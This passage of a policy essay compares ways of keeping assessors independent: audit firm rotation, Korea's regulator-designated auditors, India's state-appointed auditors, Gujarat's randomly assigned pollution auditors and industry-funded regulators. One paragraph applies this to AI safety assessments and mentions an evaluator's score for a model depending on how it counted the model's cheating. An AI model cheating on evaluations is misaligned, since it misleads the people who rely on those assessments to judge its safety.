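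ICAS, the professional body of Scotland's chartered accountants, reviewed the earlier research and found it inconclusive. It saw some evidence that firm rotation improves independence in appearance, but most research did not show a similar gain for independence in fact. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015), another review, concluded that nobody had shown that the benefits exceed the costs. An institute of the audit firm EY published that review, and large audit firms stand to lose long-standing clients under rotation, but the independent research doesn't contradict the review's conclusion.

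The European reform was also meant to open a market that four large firms dominate. Rotation gives smaller firms more chances to bid, but, as *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* points out, frequent tenders may favour large firms that can afford to prepare many bids. A big bank that only these four firms can audit has two candidates left if one firm must leave and another sells consulting services the bank can't give up.

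### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

Section 207 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required a study of firm rotation, and the audit office of Congress found no clear evidence that rotation had benefits. In August 2011, the PCAOB reopened the question by asking for comments on whether to limit how long an audit firm could serve a client, perhaps only for firms that had served a client for more than ten years. It held public hearings in 2012.

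Most companies and audit firms that replied to the PCAOB opposed mandatory firm rotation, mainly because of the cost and the loss of knowledge about the client. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would have forbidden the PCAOB to require rotation. The Senate did not pass the bill, but the PCAOB still dropped the project in early 2014, which Horton and colleagues attribute to political pressure. In 2017 it adopted a milder rule that requires auditors to state in their reports how long they have served the client.

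The PCAOB dropped firm rotation without trying it. The weak evidence gave opponents a good argument, but it did not show that rotation fails. Similar pressure weakened the European rule, which was first proposed as a six-year limit and ended up as a ten-year limit that can be extended.

### Two auditors at once in France

France has long required companies that publish group accounts to appoint two audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign one report, for which both are responsible. If their terms end in different years, one firm can stay while the other is replaced, which brings in a new auditor without losing all the accumulated knowledge of the client. The European Union encourages joint audits by allowing joint auditors to serve for up to 24 years, on the grounds that a second auditor strengthens scepticism and helps smaller firms gain experience.

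A second auditor makes a false pass harder to obtain, at least if the client doesn't control the choice. Suppose again that three out of ten auditors would pass a borderline set of accounts. If an authority picked two at random, the chance that both were lenient would be 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%, compared with 30% for a single auditor. But French companies choose both auditors, and a company that knows which three are lenient can appoint two of them. Joint audits also cost more to coordinate, and each firm may rely too much on the other's work. Denmark had a similar requirement and abolished it in 2005.

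## Having the regulator assign the auditor: South Korea

In South Korea, the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), the public authority that examines company accounts, chooses the auditor for many companies, at least for some years. Under this system, called designation, the company must hire and pay the audit firm the FSS names. Since 1991 the authorities have designated auditors for companies with warning signs, such as heavy debt. Since 2020 they have also designated them for ordinary listed companies, which choose their own auditor for six years and then must accept a designated one for three.

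### Companies with warning signs

Until 1984, the Korean accountants' professional institute assigned every company's auditor, and audits had a poor reputation because auditors gained nothing from doing better work. The government then let companies choose freely, but the reputation of audits stayed poor, and critics now blamed unrestrained competition. The 1991 rule was a compromise, as Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013) explain in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* Most companies could still choose their auditors, but the regulator chose for those whose managers had the most reason to pressure an auditor. The grounds for assigning an auditor included heavy debt, large loans to related parties, restrictions on trading in the company's shares and an improper change of auditor.

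The regulator ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets. It assigned the top-ranked audit firm to the largest company, the next firm to the next company, and so on, returning to the top of the list when it ran out of firms. A company could hardly predict which auditor it would get, and it had to give up its current one.

Each year the regulator decided whether to continue a designation. More than half of the designations that Bae and colleagues studied ended after one year, and no designation could last longer than three. The company could then keep the designated auditor, return to the old one or hire another. In the year after a designation ended, 47% of companies changed auditor, so a designated auditor had a roughly even chance of keeping the client and still had some reason to please it.

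### Two studies with opposite results

Researchers have mostly judged designated auditors by their clients' discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on management's estimates. An accrual is income or expense that a company records before the cash moves, such as a sale on credit. Bae and colleagues estimated the normal level for each industry and year with this regression:

current accruals ÷ assets = a ÷ assets + b × (change in revenue − change in receivables) ÷ assets + residual

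The residual is the discretionary part. Suppose a company with assets of 100 billion won has accruals of 5 billion, and the regression predicts 3 billion. Its discretionary accruals are then 2% of assets, which may mean managers have inflated profit.

In *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, Yi and Kim (2009) found significantly lower discretionary accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their auditors freely. The accruals were also lower than at companies that had changed auditor voluntarily. They concluded that designation restrains managers who want to inflate profits.

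Bae and colleagues found no such benefit in 8,618 yearly observations of listed companies between 1993 and 2008, of which 1,024 had a designated auditor. Discretionary accruals did not differ significantly when increases in profit were counted as positive and decreases as negative, but they were larger under designation when only their size was measured. Designated auditors also recorded fewer hours, charged about 29% more and were no more likely to object to the accounts, after allowing for the companies' condition.

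The two studies used different comparison groups. Yi and Kim compared companies that had a designated auditor with companies that had never had one. Bae and colleagues reproduced Yi and Kim's result, but it changed when they added the years in which the designated companies had chosen their own auditors. In a later version of the study, Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) again found no improvement when they compared companies with and without designation over time.

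### Why troubled companies make a poor comparison

The regulator picked these companies because something was wrong with them. In the 2013 sample, 36% had made a loss the year before, compared with 21% of the others, and 12% owed more than they owned, compared with 2%. Companies in that state often have to write off unsold stock and unpaid customer bills. The write-offs reduce profit, so the company's discretionary accruals look low, as if a strict auditor had intervened. But the write-offs are also large, so the same company looks badly audited when a researcher measures only the size of the accruals and ignores whether they raise or lower profit. The companies' poor condition could therefore have contributed to both the favourable result and the unfavourable one.

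A strict auditor can also cause such write-offs, and measuring only the size of accruals would count them against the auditor. The size of the estimate is also odd. Bae and colleagues put the effect of designation at 16% of assets, but the plain averages were 9.8% with designation and 8.7% without. They report that the direction of the result did not depend on their statistical correction for how the regulator chose companies.

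Comparing a company with itself over time controls for its permanent traits but not for the crisis that led the regulator to designate its auditor. Accruals fell and audit hours rose in the year after companies were released from designation, which Bae and colleagues take as evidence against designation. But the regulator tends to release a company once the problem has passed, so the company's recovery could also explain these changes.

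Other Korean research is more favourable to designation. *A Study on Auditor Designation System* (Kim and Hong, 2021) describes a study of 11,092 yearly observations from 2001 to 2011, which found that companies recognised bad news more cautiously during designation than before or after it. In *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020), Korean auditors judged an invented case about an asset that had lost value. The results suggested that designation might make auditors less willing to accept a client's aggressive accounting and more likely to agree with one another. As with the Chinese questionnaire, no real client was involved.

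### Six years of choice, then three without

South Korea adopted a much larger scheme after a fraud of 5.7 trillion won (about $5 billion) at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering that the company's auditor, Anjin, had overlooked. The National Assembly rewrote the audit law in 2017. Most of the changes applied from November 2018, and the first three-year auditor designations began with the 2020 accounts.

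The periodic rule covers large unlisted companies run by a controlling shareholder and all listed companies except those on KONEX, a small market for young firms. After choosing its own auditor for six consecutive years, a company must use one designated by the regulator for the next three. So many companies were due at the start that the authorities designated auditors for only the 220 largest in the first year and left the rest for later years.

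Alongside the periodic rule, the regulator still designates auditors for companies that show warning signs. The reform added grounds for this, which now include three years of operating losses and frequent changes of chief executive. If an auditor resigns because the company withheld documents or put improper pressure on its opinion, the regulator can also name the successor, so the company can't replace a strict auditor with a milder one.

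Like rotation, the periodic rule also limits how long a freely chosen auditor can keep a client. In the earlier invented example, a term limit gave the assessor a financial reason to be honest only in its last three years. If designation removes the threat of dismissal in the three assigned years, the auditor has an incentive to be honest in six years out of nine, compared with three out of ten under Europe's basic limit. This assumes that the old auditor does not hope to return after the three assigned years.

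### Matching, objections and fees

According to Kim and Hong, the rules after the reform sorted companies into five groups by assets, with the top group starting at 5 trillion won. Audit firms were also sorted into five groups, based on their number of accountants, audit revenue, quality-control staff, ability to pay damages and number of listed clients. An audit firm needed at least 600 accountants to be in the top group. Within each group, the rules matched the companies with the most assets to the highest-scoring audit firms.

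For a company whose financial year ends in December, the FSS fixes the list on 1 September and sends a provisional notice in October. The company has two weeks to object. After the final notice in November, it has another week to ask for a different auditor and two weeks to sign a contract.

양's *금감원, 내년 1193개사 감사인 지정 예고* explains which requests the FSS accepted in 2026. A company in its first year of designation could ask once for an audit firm from a higher group or for another firm from the same group. Some, including those under the periodic rule, could ask for a firm from a lower group, which may be cheaper. A company could also object that the auditor lacked independence or did not know the company's industry.

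These requests give back some of the choice that designation removes. Suppose again that three out of ten auditors are lenient and the company knows which. A random pick by the authority gives it one of them 30% of the time. If it can reject one strict auditor and get another random pick, the chance rises to

3/10 + (7/10 × 3/9) ≈ 53%.

At a discussion that Asia Economy hosted in February 2024, one participant proposed that the authorities name several auditors and let the company choose. With three names on the list, the chance that at least one is lenient is about 71%. A company with a real objection to an auditor still needs a way to raise it, but the authority can ask for a reason and check it, whereas a company with a free second pick doesn't have to give one.

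The authority names the auditor but lets the auditor and the company negotiate the fee, the reverse of New York's rule for garages. Because the company can't hire a rival, a designated auditor can ask for a higher fee. If the fee is excessive, the company can request a different auditor.

After the three years, the company chooses its own auditor again. Participants in the Asia Economy discussion said that the designated auditor is then replaced, so it has little to gain from pleasing the client in its last year. They also said that a drawback is that an auditor may need one or two years to understand a large company, and the next auditor has to start over.

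### A better comparison

The periodic rule applies to companies after six years, whatever the state of their accounts, so healthy companies with designated auditors can be compared with healthy companies that still choose their own. The comparison is imperfect because the largest companies went first and those with a clean official review could be exempted. But the first year was limited to 220 of the companies that were due, and those just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar.

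In *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, Kim and Kim used earnings smoothing to measure reporting quality. A company smooths its earnings when it uses accounting estimates to move profit from good years to bad ones, which hides how risky the business is. They found that periodic designation was associated with better reporting, and the result held with other measures and research designs. The effect varied with the auditor's characteristics.

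This is the best support so far for Korea's reform, but it reflects the combined effect of two changes. The designated companies got a new audit firm and lost the power to choose it at the same time. In Italy, where companies chose the new firm themselves, Horton and colleagues found no measurable gain from changing firms. The contrast suggests that assignment has some benefit beyond that of changing firms, but the two studies used different measures in different countries.

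### The improvement that came a year early

The Korean Accounting Association, an academic body, evaluated the reform for the authorities and found that much of the improvement came before designated auditors started work. According to Asia Economy's *Half of Listed Companies Subject to 'Auditor Designation System'... Audit Fees Soar*, discretionary accruals at companies due for periodic designation fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before designation began. If the association measured accruals against assets, as is usual, a company with assets of 100 billion won would have reported 1.6 billion won less in estimated profit. Auditors also made more corrections to the accounts in 2019.

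Companies read this as proof that replacing the auditor is enough. In 2019 they still had auditors they had chosen themselves, who became stricter because another auditor was about to take over. They argue that ordinary rotation would have the same effect and let companies keep choosing their auditors.

The argument is partly sound, because Italian audits also looked stricter in an auditor's last term, although companies there chose the successor themselves. But a departing auditor has less to fear from a successor whom the client selects, since a company with something to hide can look for one who won't investigate closely. In Korea, neither the auditor nor the company could know who would take over the audit in 2020. The early improvement may therefore have been a response to the coming assignment. In a survey that Kim and Hong describe, audit firms predicted better audits in 2019 as well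 as in 2020, while companies expected little change.

Discretionary accruals did not fall further after 2019, but the designated auditors may still have helped by keeping them from rising. These companies had already reached the norm, since discretionary accruals average about zero across all companies in a standard model. Other parts of the reform took effect around the same time and may also have contributed. To separate the effect of changing auditors from the effect of having one assigned, a regulator would have to make two similar groups of companies change auditor in the same year and let only one group choose its new auditor, which Korea did not do.

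### What it cost

The average audit fee of a listed company rose from 125 million won (about $110,000) in 2017 to 283 million won (about $250,000) in 2021. These figures come from a survey by the Korea Listed Companies Association, which wanted the system changed, and are cited in Ji's *Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years (Comprehensive)*. Over the same period, the share of listed companies with a designated auditor rose from 8.4% to more than 54%.

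The new law also made audits more expensive by introducing standard audit hours (a benchmark for how long the audit of a given company should take) and tighter checks of companies' internal accounting controls. The survey average does not separate the effects of these changes from that of designation, but figures from the accountants' institute allow a rough split between higher hourly fees and longer audits. The average fee per hour rose 26%, from 78,000 won in 2017 to 98,000 won in 2020. If it was about the same in 2021, hours must have grown by about 80% to account for the total increase, so most of it came from longer audits.

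Designation itself accounts for some of those hours, as the Accounting Association's figures show for companies that received designated auditors under the periodic rule.

| Average per company | 2019, own auditor | 2020, designated | 2021, designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee (million won) | 136 | 197 | 230 |
| Audit hours | 1,696 | 2,025 | 2,193 |

In 2020 the fee rose by 45%, about equally because auditors worked 19% more hours and because they charged about 20% more per hour. Hourly fees stayed level at companies without designation, which suggests that designated auditors charged more because they had a stronger bargaining position. The increase is a real burden, but much smaller than the doubling that companies complained about. The accountants' institute replied that fees had already been too low in 2017, because hourly fees had fallen for years while companies could play audit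 firms off against each other.

Companies also complained that designated auditors made unreasonable requests for documents. These auditors can be blamed for missing a fraud but gain nothing by being helpful, so they may well ask for more than they need. Excessive caution wastes the client's money, though regulators usually worry more about leniency.

### How the rule loosened

In 2022 the Financial Services Commission, the government body that sets financial policy, formed a task force to review the reform. Companies asked it to abolish the reform or lengthen the period in which they choose their own auditor. The Accounting Association suggested nine years of choice instead of six, because it found no difference in audit quality between the two. Kim and Hong cite another study, which had found that quality rose until the sixth year with the same auditor and then declined. In the invented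 example, nine years of choice would reduce the share of the cycle in which the incentive favours honesty from two thirds to a half.

The authorities kept the six-plus-three rule but added a body to settle disputes between companies and auditors. They also eased other parts of the reform. Asia Economy's *To Companies Excelling in Governance and Utilizing Digital Audit Technology* reports that companies with assets under 20 billion won need not apply the standard audit hours until 2027.

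A company could already escape its periodic designation, and choose its new auditor itself, by passing the regulator's review of its accounts. To request a review, it needed clean reports on its internal controls and had to promise not to hire its current auditor for the next three years. A company that had passed a review in the previous six years was also exempt. Some of those reviews examine only one accounting issue, and one critic cited by Kim and Hong thought these single-issue reviews should not count.

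In December 2024 the authorities announced an exemption for companies that oversee their accounts and auditors well. These companies can postpone designation once, for three years, which lets them choose their own auditors for nine years. A panel of seven private experts judges the applicants. According to Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2025), the first three to qualify were the tobacco company KT&G, KB Financial Group and Hyundai Motor Securities. A panel can see good procedures more easily than good judgement, so it could exempt a company like Enron, whose audit committee had good procedures.

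### After the designated auditor leaves

The first companies to complete three years of designation chose their own auditors again in 2023. *Does Excellence in Corporate Governance Restrain Audit Fee Discounting* (2025) found that these companies' audit fees then fell significantly, though less at those with an audit committee. The average fee of all listed companies also fell, from 265 million won in 2023 to 246 million in 2026, according to Asia Today's *금감원, 회계법인 ‘저가 수임’ 경고…감사시간 줄면 즉시 감리*.

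A lower fee may mean that the designated auditor had overcharged. The FSS fears that auditors are also spending less time on the work, and has promised to investigate immediately where hours fall sharply without good reason. In October 2026 the Financial Services Commission said it would examine the accounts of companies with such drops before the end of the year. 박 (2026) reports in *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토* that companies were also asking for discounts because auditors now use AI. Low-balling can return as soon as companies can choose their auditor again, since a new auditor has up to six years to recover the loss.

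The regulator itself reviews a listed company's accounts about once every 20 years on average, according to Asia Today's *20년에 한 번 감리론 늦다”…금감원, 회계감독 체계 개편 시동*. For most companies, the designated auditor is therefore the most frequent outside check on what their chosen auditor accepted.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

In October 2026 the FSS notified 1,193 companies that it would designate their auditors for 2027. Of these, 404 came under the periodic rule, including 92 new ones. The other 789 were designated because of warning signs or another special reason, most often a plan to list on the stock exchange. According to 박's *지난해 감사인 지정회사 1971곳…3년 연속 증가*, designation covered 961 listed companies the year before, about 35% of all listed companies and well below the peak.

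More than half of all designations in 2025 went to the group that contains the four largest audit firms. A draft rule of July 2026 would let some medium-sized firms audit larger companies if they scored well on quality (성, 2026, *우수 회계법인에 상위 상장사 감사 허용⋯규정변경 예고*). When the authority assigns clients, it also has to reward quality. The draft rule would do this, unlike the system before 1984, in which good work brought an auditor no more clients than bad work.

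The periodic rule may not last. Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026) reported on 30 November that the authorities would review it from scratch starting in 2027, because fees had risen and some research could not confirm that audits had improved. In June the head of the FSS had said that audit quality improved after the 2017 reform. Kim and Kim's results support that claim, but most of the older evidence concerns troubled companies and is of little use in judging the periodic rule.

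### India's state-owned companies

India uses permanent assignment for one class of company. Under its Companies Act of 2013, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits the government's accounts, appoints the auditor of every company in which the central or state governments hold at least 51% of the shares. Private audit firms apply to join the CAG's panel, and the CAG matches them to companies based on their size and experience. The company pays the fee, but its managers have no say in the appointment.

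Ministries own these companies and may not welcome bad news about them, so it matters who appoints the auditors on the state's behalf. A ministry that appointed them itself would be choosing who assesses its own management. The CAG holds a constitutional office and can be removed only in the same way as a Supreme Court judge.

Korea's designated auditors know that most clients will soon be free to choose their own auditor again, whereas an Indian audit firm that wants to keep working for state companies must satisfy the CAG every year. The CAG can tell the auditor how to conduct the audit. After receiving the report, it has 60 days to carry out a supplementary audit and publish comments, which go to the company's shareholders with the accounts. State and private companies differ too much for a simple comparison to show whether this produces better audits. But an auditor that overlooks a problem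 to help the managers risks being publicly corrected by the CAG, which also decides on its next appointment.

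## Paying assessors from a common fund: the Gujarat experiment and industry levies

South Korea's regulator assigns auditors but lets them negotiate their fees with the companies they audit. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants controlled neither the choice of pollution auditor nor the fee, because researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a common fund. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares 233 plants under this arrangement with 240 that kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants with assigned auditors later polluted less.

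### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's waste water and smoke, and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

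The rules already included several common safeguards. Audit teams needed a certificate from the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which they had to renew every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor, and the auditor's readings received little scrutiny.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the required samples. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to one of the study's funders, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their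 audit business, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) thought the audit reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory look. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, complaining that GPCB never used them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered GPCB to act on the reports, as Pande (2016) recounts in a teaching case.

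### The four parts of the new scheme

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About nine in ten of the 473 plants were textile factories. The researchers changed four things for the 233 plants in the treatment group.

1. Random assignment. The researchers asked all eligible audit firms whether they wanted to take part, and more volunteered than the scheme needed. Each firm received a number of plants in proportion to its number of certified teams. The plant had to accept the auditor it got.
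2. A flat fee from a central pool. The auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. The money came from research funds, so the plants did not pay into the pool.
3. Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
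4. A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, which measures how widely they varied. If an auditor reported 140 units of a pollutant, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant would be (140 − 200) ÷ 100 = −0.6. An overall score of zero meant that the auditor had matched the back-checks on average. Because errors in opposite directions could cancel out, the score was better at detecting auditors who always reported too little than careless ones.

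### What the back-checks revealed

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the control group, which still chose their own auditors. Nobody had told those auditors that this might happen. The differences were largest for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported 7% of the plants as above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

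The back-check readings were more spread out than the auditors' readings, with more very high and very low values. If the auditors' readings had clustered just below the limit because plants clean their smoke only as far as the law demands, the back-check readings would have clustered there too. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to put it just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

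The table covers eight water and air pollutants together, with approximate shares.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Some of the 29-point difference could have arisen even with honest auditors, because plants knew the audit date and could run their filters properly that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But plants with an assigned auditor also knew the date, and their difference was only five points. Most of the difference in the control group therefore reflects what the auditors chose to report.

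Some false reporting continued under the scheme. At plants with assigned auditors, 39% of the reported particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from cleaner waste water. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

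The estimate depends heavily on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the high readings genuine because the same plants had a record of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. GPCB's penalties explain this pattern, since a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest report. GPCB threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

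A separate part of the experiment supports this explanation. The researchers increased government inspections at some plants from about two a year to about four. GPCB cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because too many steps still separated an inspection from a possible penalty.

### The same auditors under two sets of incentives

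Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked for both groups of plants at once. Duflo and colleagues could use these firms to test whether the new scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors. If it had, each firm should have reported the same way in both groups.

The same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. This difference was at least as large as the 15-point difference across all firms, so the selection of better auditors doesn't explain the result. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with back-checks, they found an improvement similar in size to the overall one, but the estimate was less certain because they had far fewer readings.

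A firm with several teams may have sent its more careful people to the plants with back-checks, but it would still have been responding to incentives. A licensing authority that screened firms only for good character would have struggled, because the same firm that falsified readings for one plant reported much more honestly on another.

The result fits DeAngelo's account of an assessor who weighs future income against the risk of being caught. It is weaker evidence about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described. An accountant who talks himself into accepting a client's optimistic estimate may not respond to a back-check in the same way as an auditor who knowingly records a false reading without taking a sample.

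### Which of the four parts mattered

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show what random assignment would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to fail on their own. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one, even if the money came from a pool. If auditors were assigned but their work wasn't back-checked, a plant could pay them on the side. An assigned auditor may also skip the samples if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them.

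The higher fee alone is an unlikely explanation. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory charges, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor therefore earned about 5,000 rupees less from an honest audit under the new scheme than from an invented report under the old one. Taking the new fee and inventing the readings was the most profitable choice, so something else must have deterred auditors from doing that, most plausibly the back-checks and the fear of losing future work.

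The accuracy bonus began a year after the other parts of the treatment, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants had been falling during 2009, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the bonus took effect at the start of 2010. However, the researchers also drew new auditors for the plants at that time, and auditors had just seen their first-year scores. Either change could have made them stricter. The bonus was not essential, since auditors were already reporting more pollution at treatment plants than at control plants in 2009.

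Back-checks may also work when firms still choose their auditors. Among auditors working for control plants late in the experiment, those who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately, presumably because they realised that the colleges might visit any plant. Although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, it matters for regimes that can inspect assessors but can't stop firms from choosing them.

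New York controls the price of an emissions test but not the choice of garage, while Korea controls the choice of auditor but not the fee. Of the three, only the Gujarat experiment controlled both price and choice and checked the results. The schemes can't be compared directly, though, because assessing cars, accounts and factories involves different work.

gulzar05 (2015), an Indian policy blog, objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that randomly assigned auditors are better than ones whom the firm selects and pays. According to the blog, some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. That weakens a claim by Duflo and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no market where the audited party did not hire its auditor. Korea's regulator had been designating auditors since 1991. But few people would have guessed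 that the gap was as large as 7% against 59%, and the blog concedes that the trial created the momentum to overcome resistance inside GPCB.

### Measuring smoke and judging accounts

A back-check works well for smoke because two competent people with the same instruments should get nearly the same reading. Some parts of a financial audit can be checked in the same way, since a second auditor can recount the stock in a warehouse or ask the bank to confirm a balance. Other parts depend on judgement, such as how much of a doubtful loan a borrower will repay, and two honest auditors may disagree widely.

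Some parts of a safety assessment are easier to check than others. Someone can rerun a test on the same version of a product or confirm that a promised safeguard exists, but it is harder to check a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Even a test score can depend on judgement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how METR counted cheating. If a back-checker had made a different but defensible choice, an honest assessor would have looked inaccurate.

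An accuracy bonus could even do harm in such cases. If pay depends on agreement with a second assessor, the first has a reason to guess the second's view and leave out unusual concerns. The authority could limit the bonus to results others can reproduce using a method fixed in advance, and ask reviewers to judge the reasoning behind the other findings.

A pollution auditor can sample an unfamiliar factory in a day, but a financial auditor may need a year to understand a large bank. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A longer assignment strengthens any personal ties between assessor and firm, though the firm still has no say over the next assignment.

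### How the scheme fared in Gujarat

GPCB adopted new audit rules on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither the auditor nor a GPCB official can influence the choice. 3ie says the rules also provide for a predetermined fee and for academic experts to recheck some of the work. GPCB was still assigning auditors at random for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

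Accounts differ on whether the state kept the common fund. A copy of the research grant's record on Grantome refers to central payment for all the audits, while J-PAL describes plants paying a fixed cost. Either way, the plant can't bargain over the amount. Neither account mentions the accuracy bonus.

The most independent evidence on the new scheme is unfavourable. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 for its 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat. *Other important issues*, a chapter of that review, found that only six reports calculated the total pollution the plant released into the air, and five of those six got it wrong. Auditors' readings did not match those of GPCB's inspectors or of the automatic monitors in the chimneys. Every auditor had measured noise only during the day, although separate limits apply at night. GPCB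 had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports. CAG concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme.

The state government replied that the law limits the concentration of pollutants, not the total amount, which fairly answers part of the criticism. CAG also looked at a small number of reports, many from power stations, refineries and other large plants, whereas the experiment had covered mainly small and medium-sized textile factories. CAG did not say whether the mismatched readings favoured the plants, so its review can't show whether false passes had become common again.

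CAG's findings do point to a weakness of flat fees. An auditor who is paid the same for a thorough audit as for a superficial one, and can't win or lose the client either way, has little reason to do more than the minimum. In the experiment, a team of economists examined every reading, but GPCB had far less capacity to do so. The state cut GPCB's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, although the number of permits the agency had granted had more than tripled since 2008.

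J-PAL's researchers have since worked with GPCB on a different solution, in which automatic monitors in factory chimneys send readings directly to the regulator and some plants in Surat trade permits to emit particles. Plants in the trading scheme cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants under the ordinary rules. A regulator may need fewer human assessors where a machine can take the measurement.

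### Random assignment spreads, but the fee stays open

Other Indian authorities have adopted the random assignment of auditors more readily than payment from a common fund. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempts plants in a middle category of polluters from routine inspection if they submit a yearly audit, and the board picks the auditor at random from its panel. Because the audit replaces the government's inspection, a false report does more damage than in Gujarat, where inspections continued.

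In August 2025, India issued national rules for environmental audits (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require random assignment of auditors to projects and bar auditors from auditing firms with which they have family or financial ties. But another clause lets auditors take on audits that the project's owner assigns to them, and the rules don't specify how this fits with random assignment. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines.

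Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules therefore don't address the conflict of interest that payment creates. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025. A former head of one board told the outlet that auditors can supply information about violations, but the authorities still have to act on it.

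### A levy on companies to fund the audit regulator

In the United States, two well-known common funds pay public authorities instead of private assessors. The authorities do the work themselves, so no assessor is chosen at random.

The first is the levy that funds the PCAOB. Public companies' share of the levy for 2026 is $280.3 million, which the PCAOB divides among them in proportion to their market value. A company with 0.1% of the total market value pays about $280,000, and very small companies pay nothing. A company can't reduce its bill by complaining about an inspection, and the PCAOB doesn't negotiate the amount. The PCAOB proposes its budget, which the SEC must approve.

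An industry levy protects the PCAOB from individual companies, but any common fund gives someone power over the total. The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which approved a smaller budget for 2026.

### User fees at the Food and Drug Administration

The second pool funds the review of new medicines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which uses them to hire reviewers. In the 2025 fiscal year, companies paid about $4.3 million for each application with clinical data and an annual fee of about $404,000 for each approved prescription product. Fees from all the industries the FDA regulates supplied a little under half of its $7.2 billion budget in 2024, and a larger share of its spending on medicines.

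The applicant owes the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, and can't choose its reviewer or apply to a rival agency instead. In these respects, the system is much safer than Europe's system for medical devices.

The weakness is that the industry helps set the terms. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry's trade associations over the fee amounts and performance goals, including how quickly it should finish its reviews. Congress then votes on the result. Critics object that companies that could not influence a reviewer individually can bargain as a group over how the reviewers work. The FDA can hardly walk away from the negotiations, because it would lose the money that pays many of its staff if the law lapsed.

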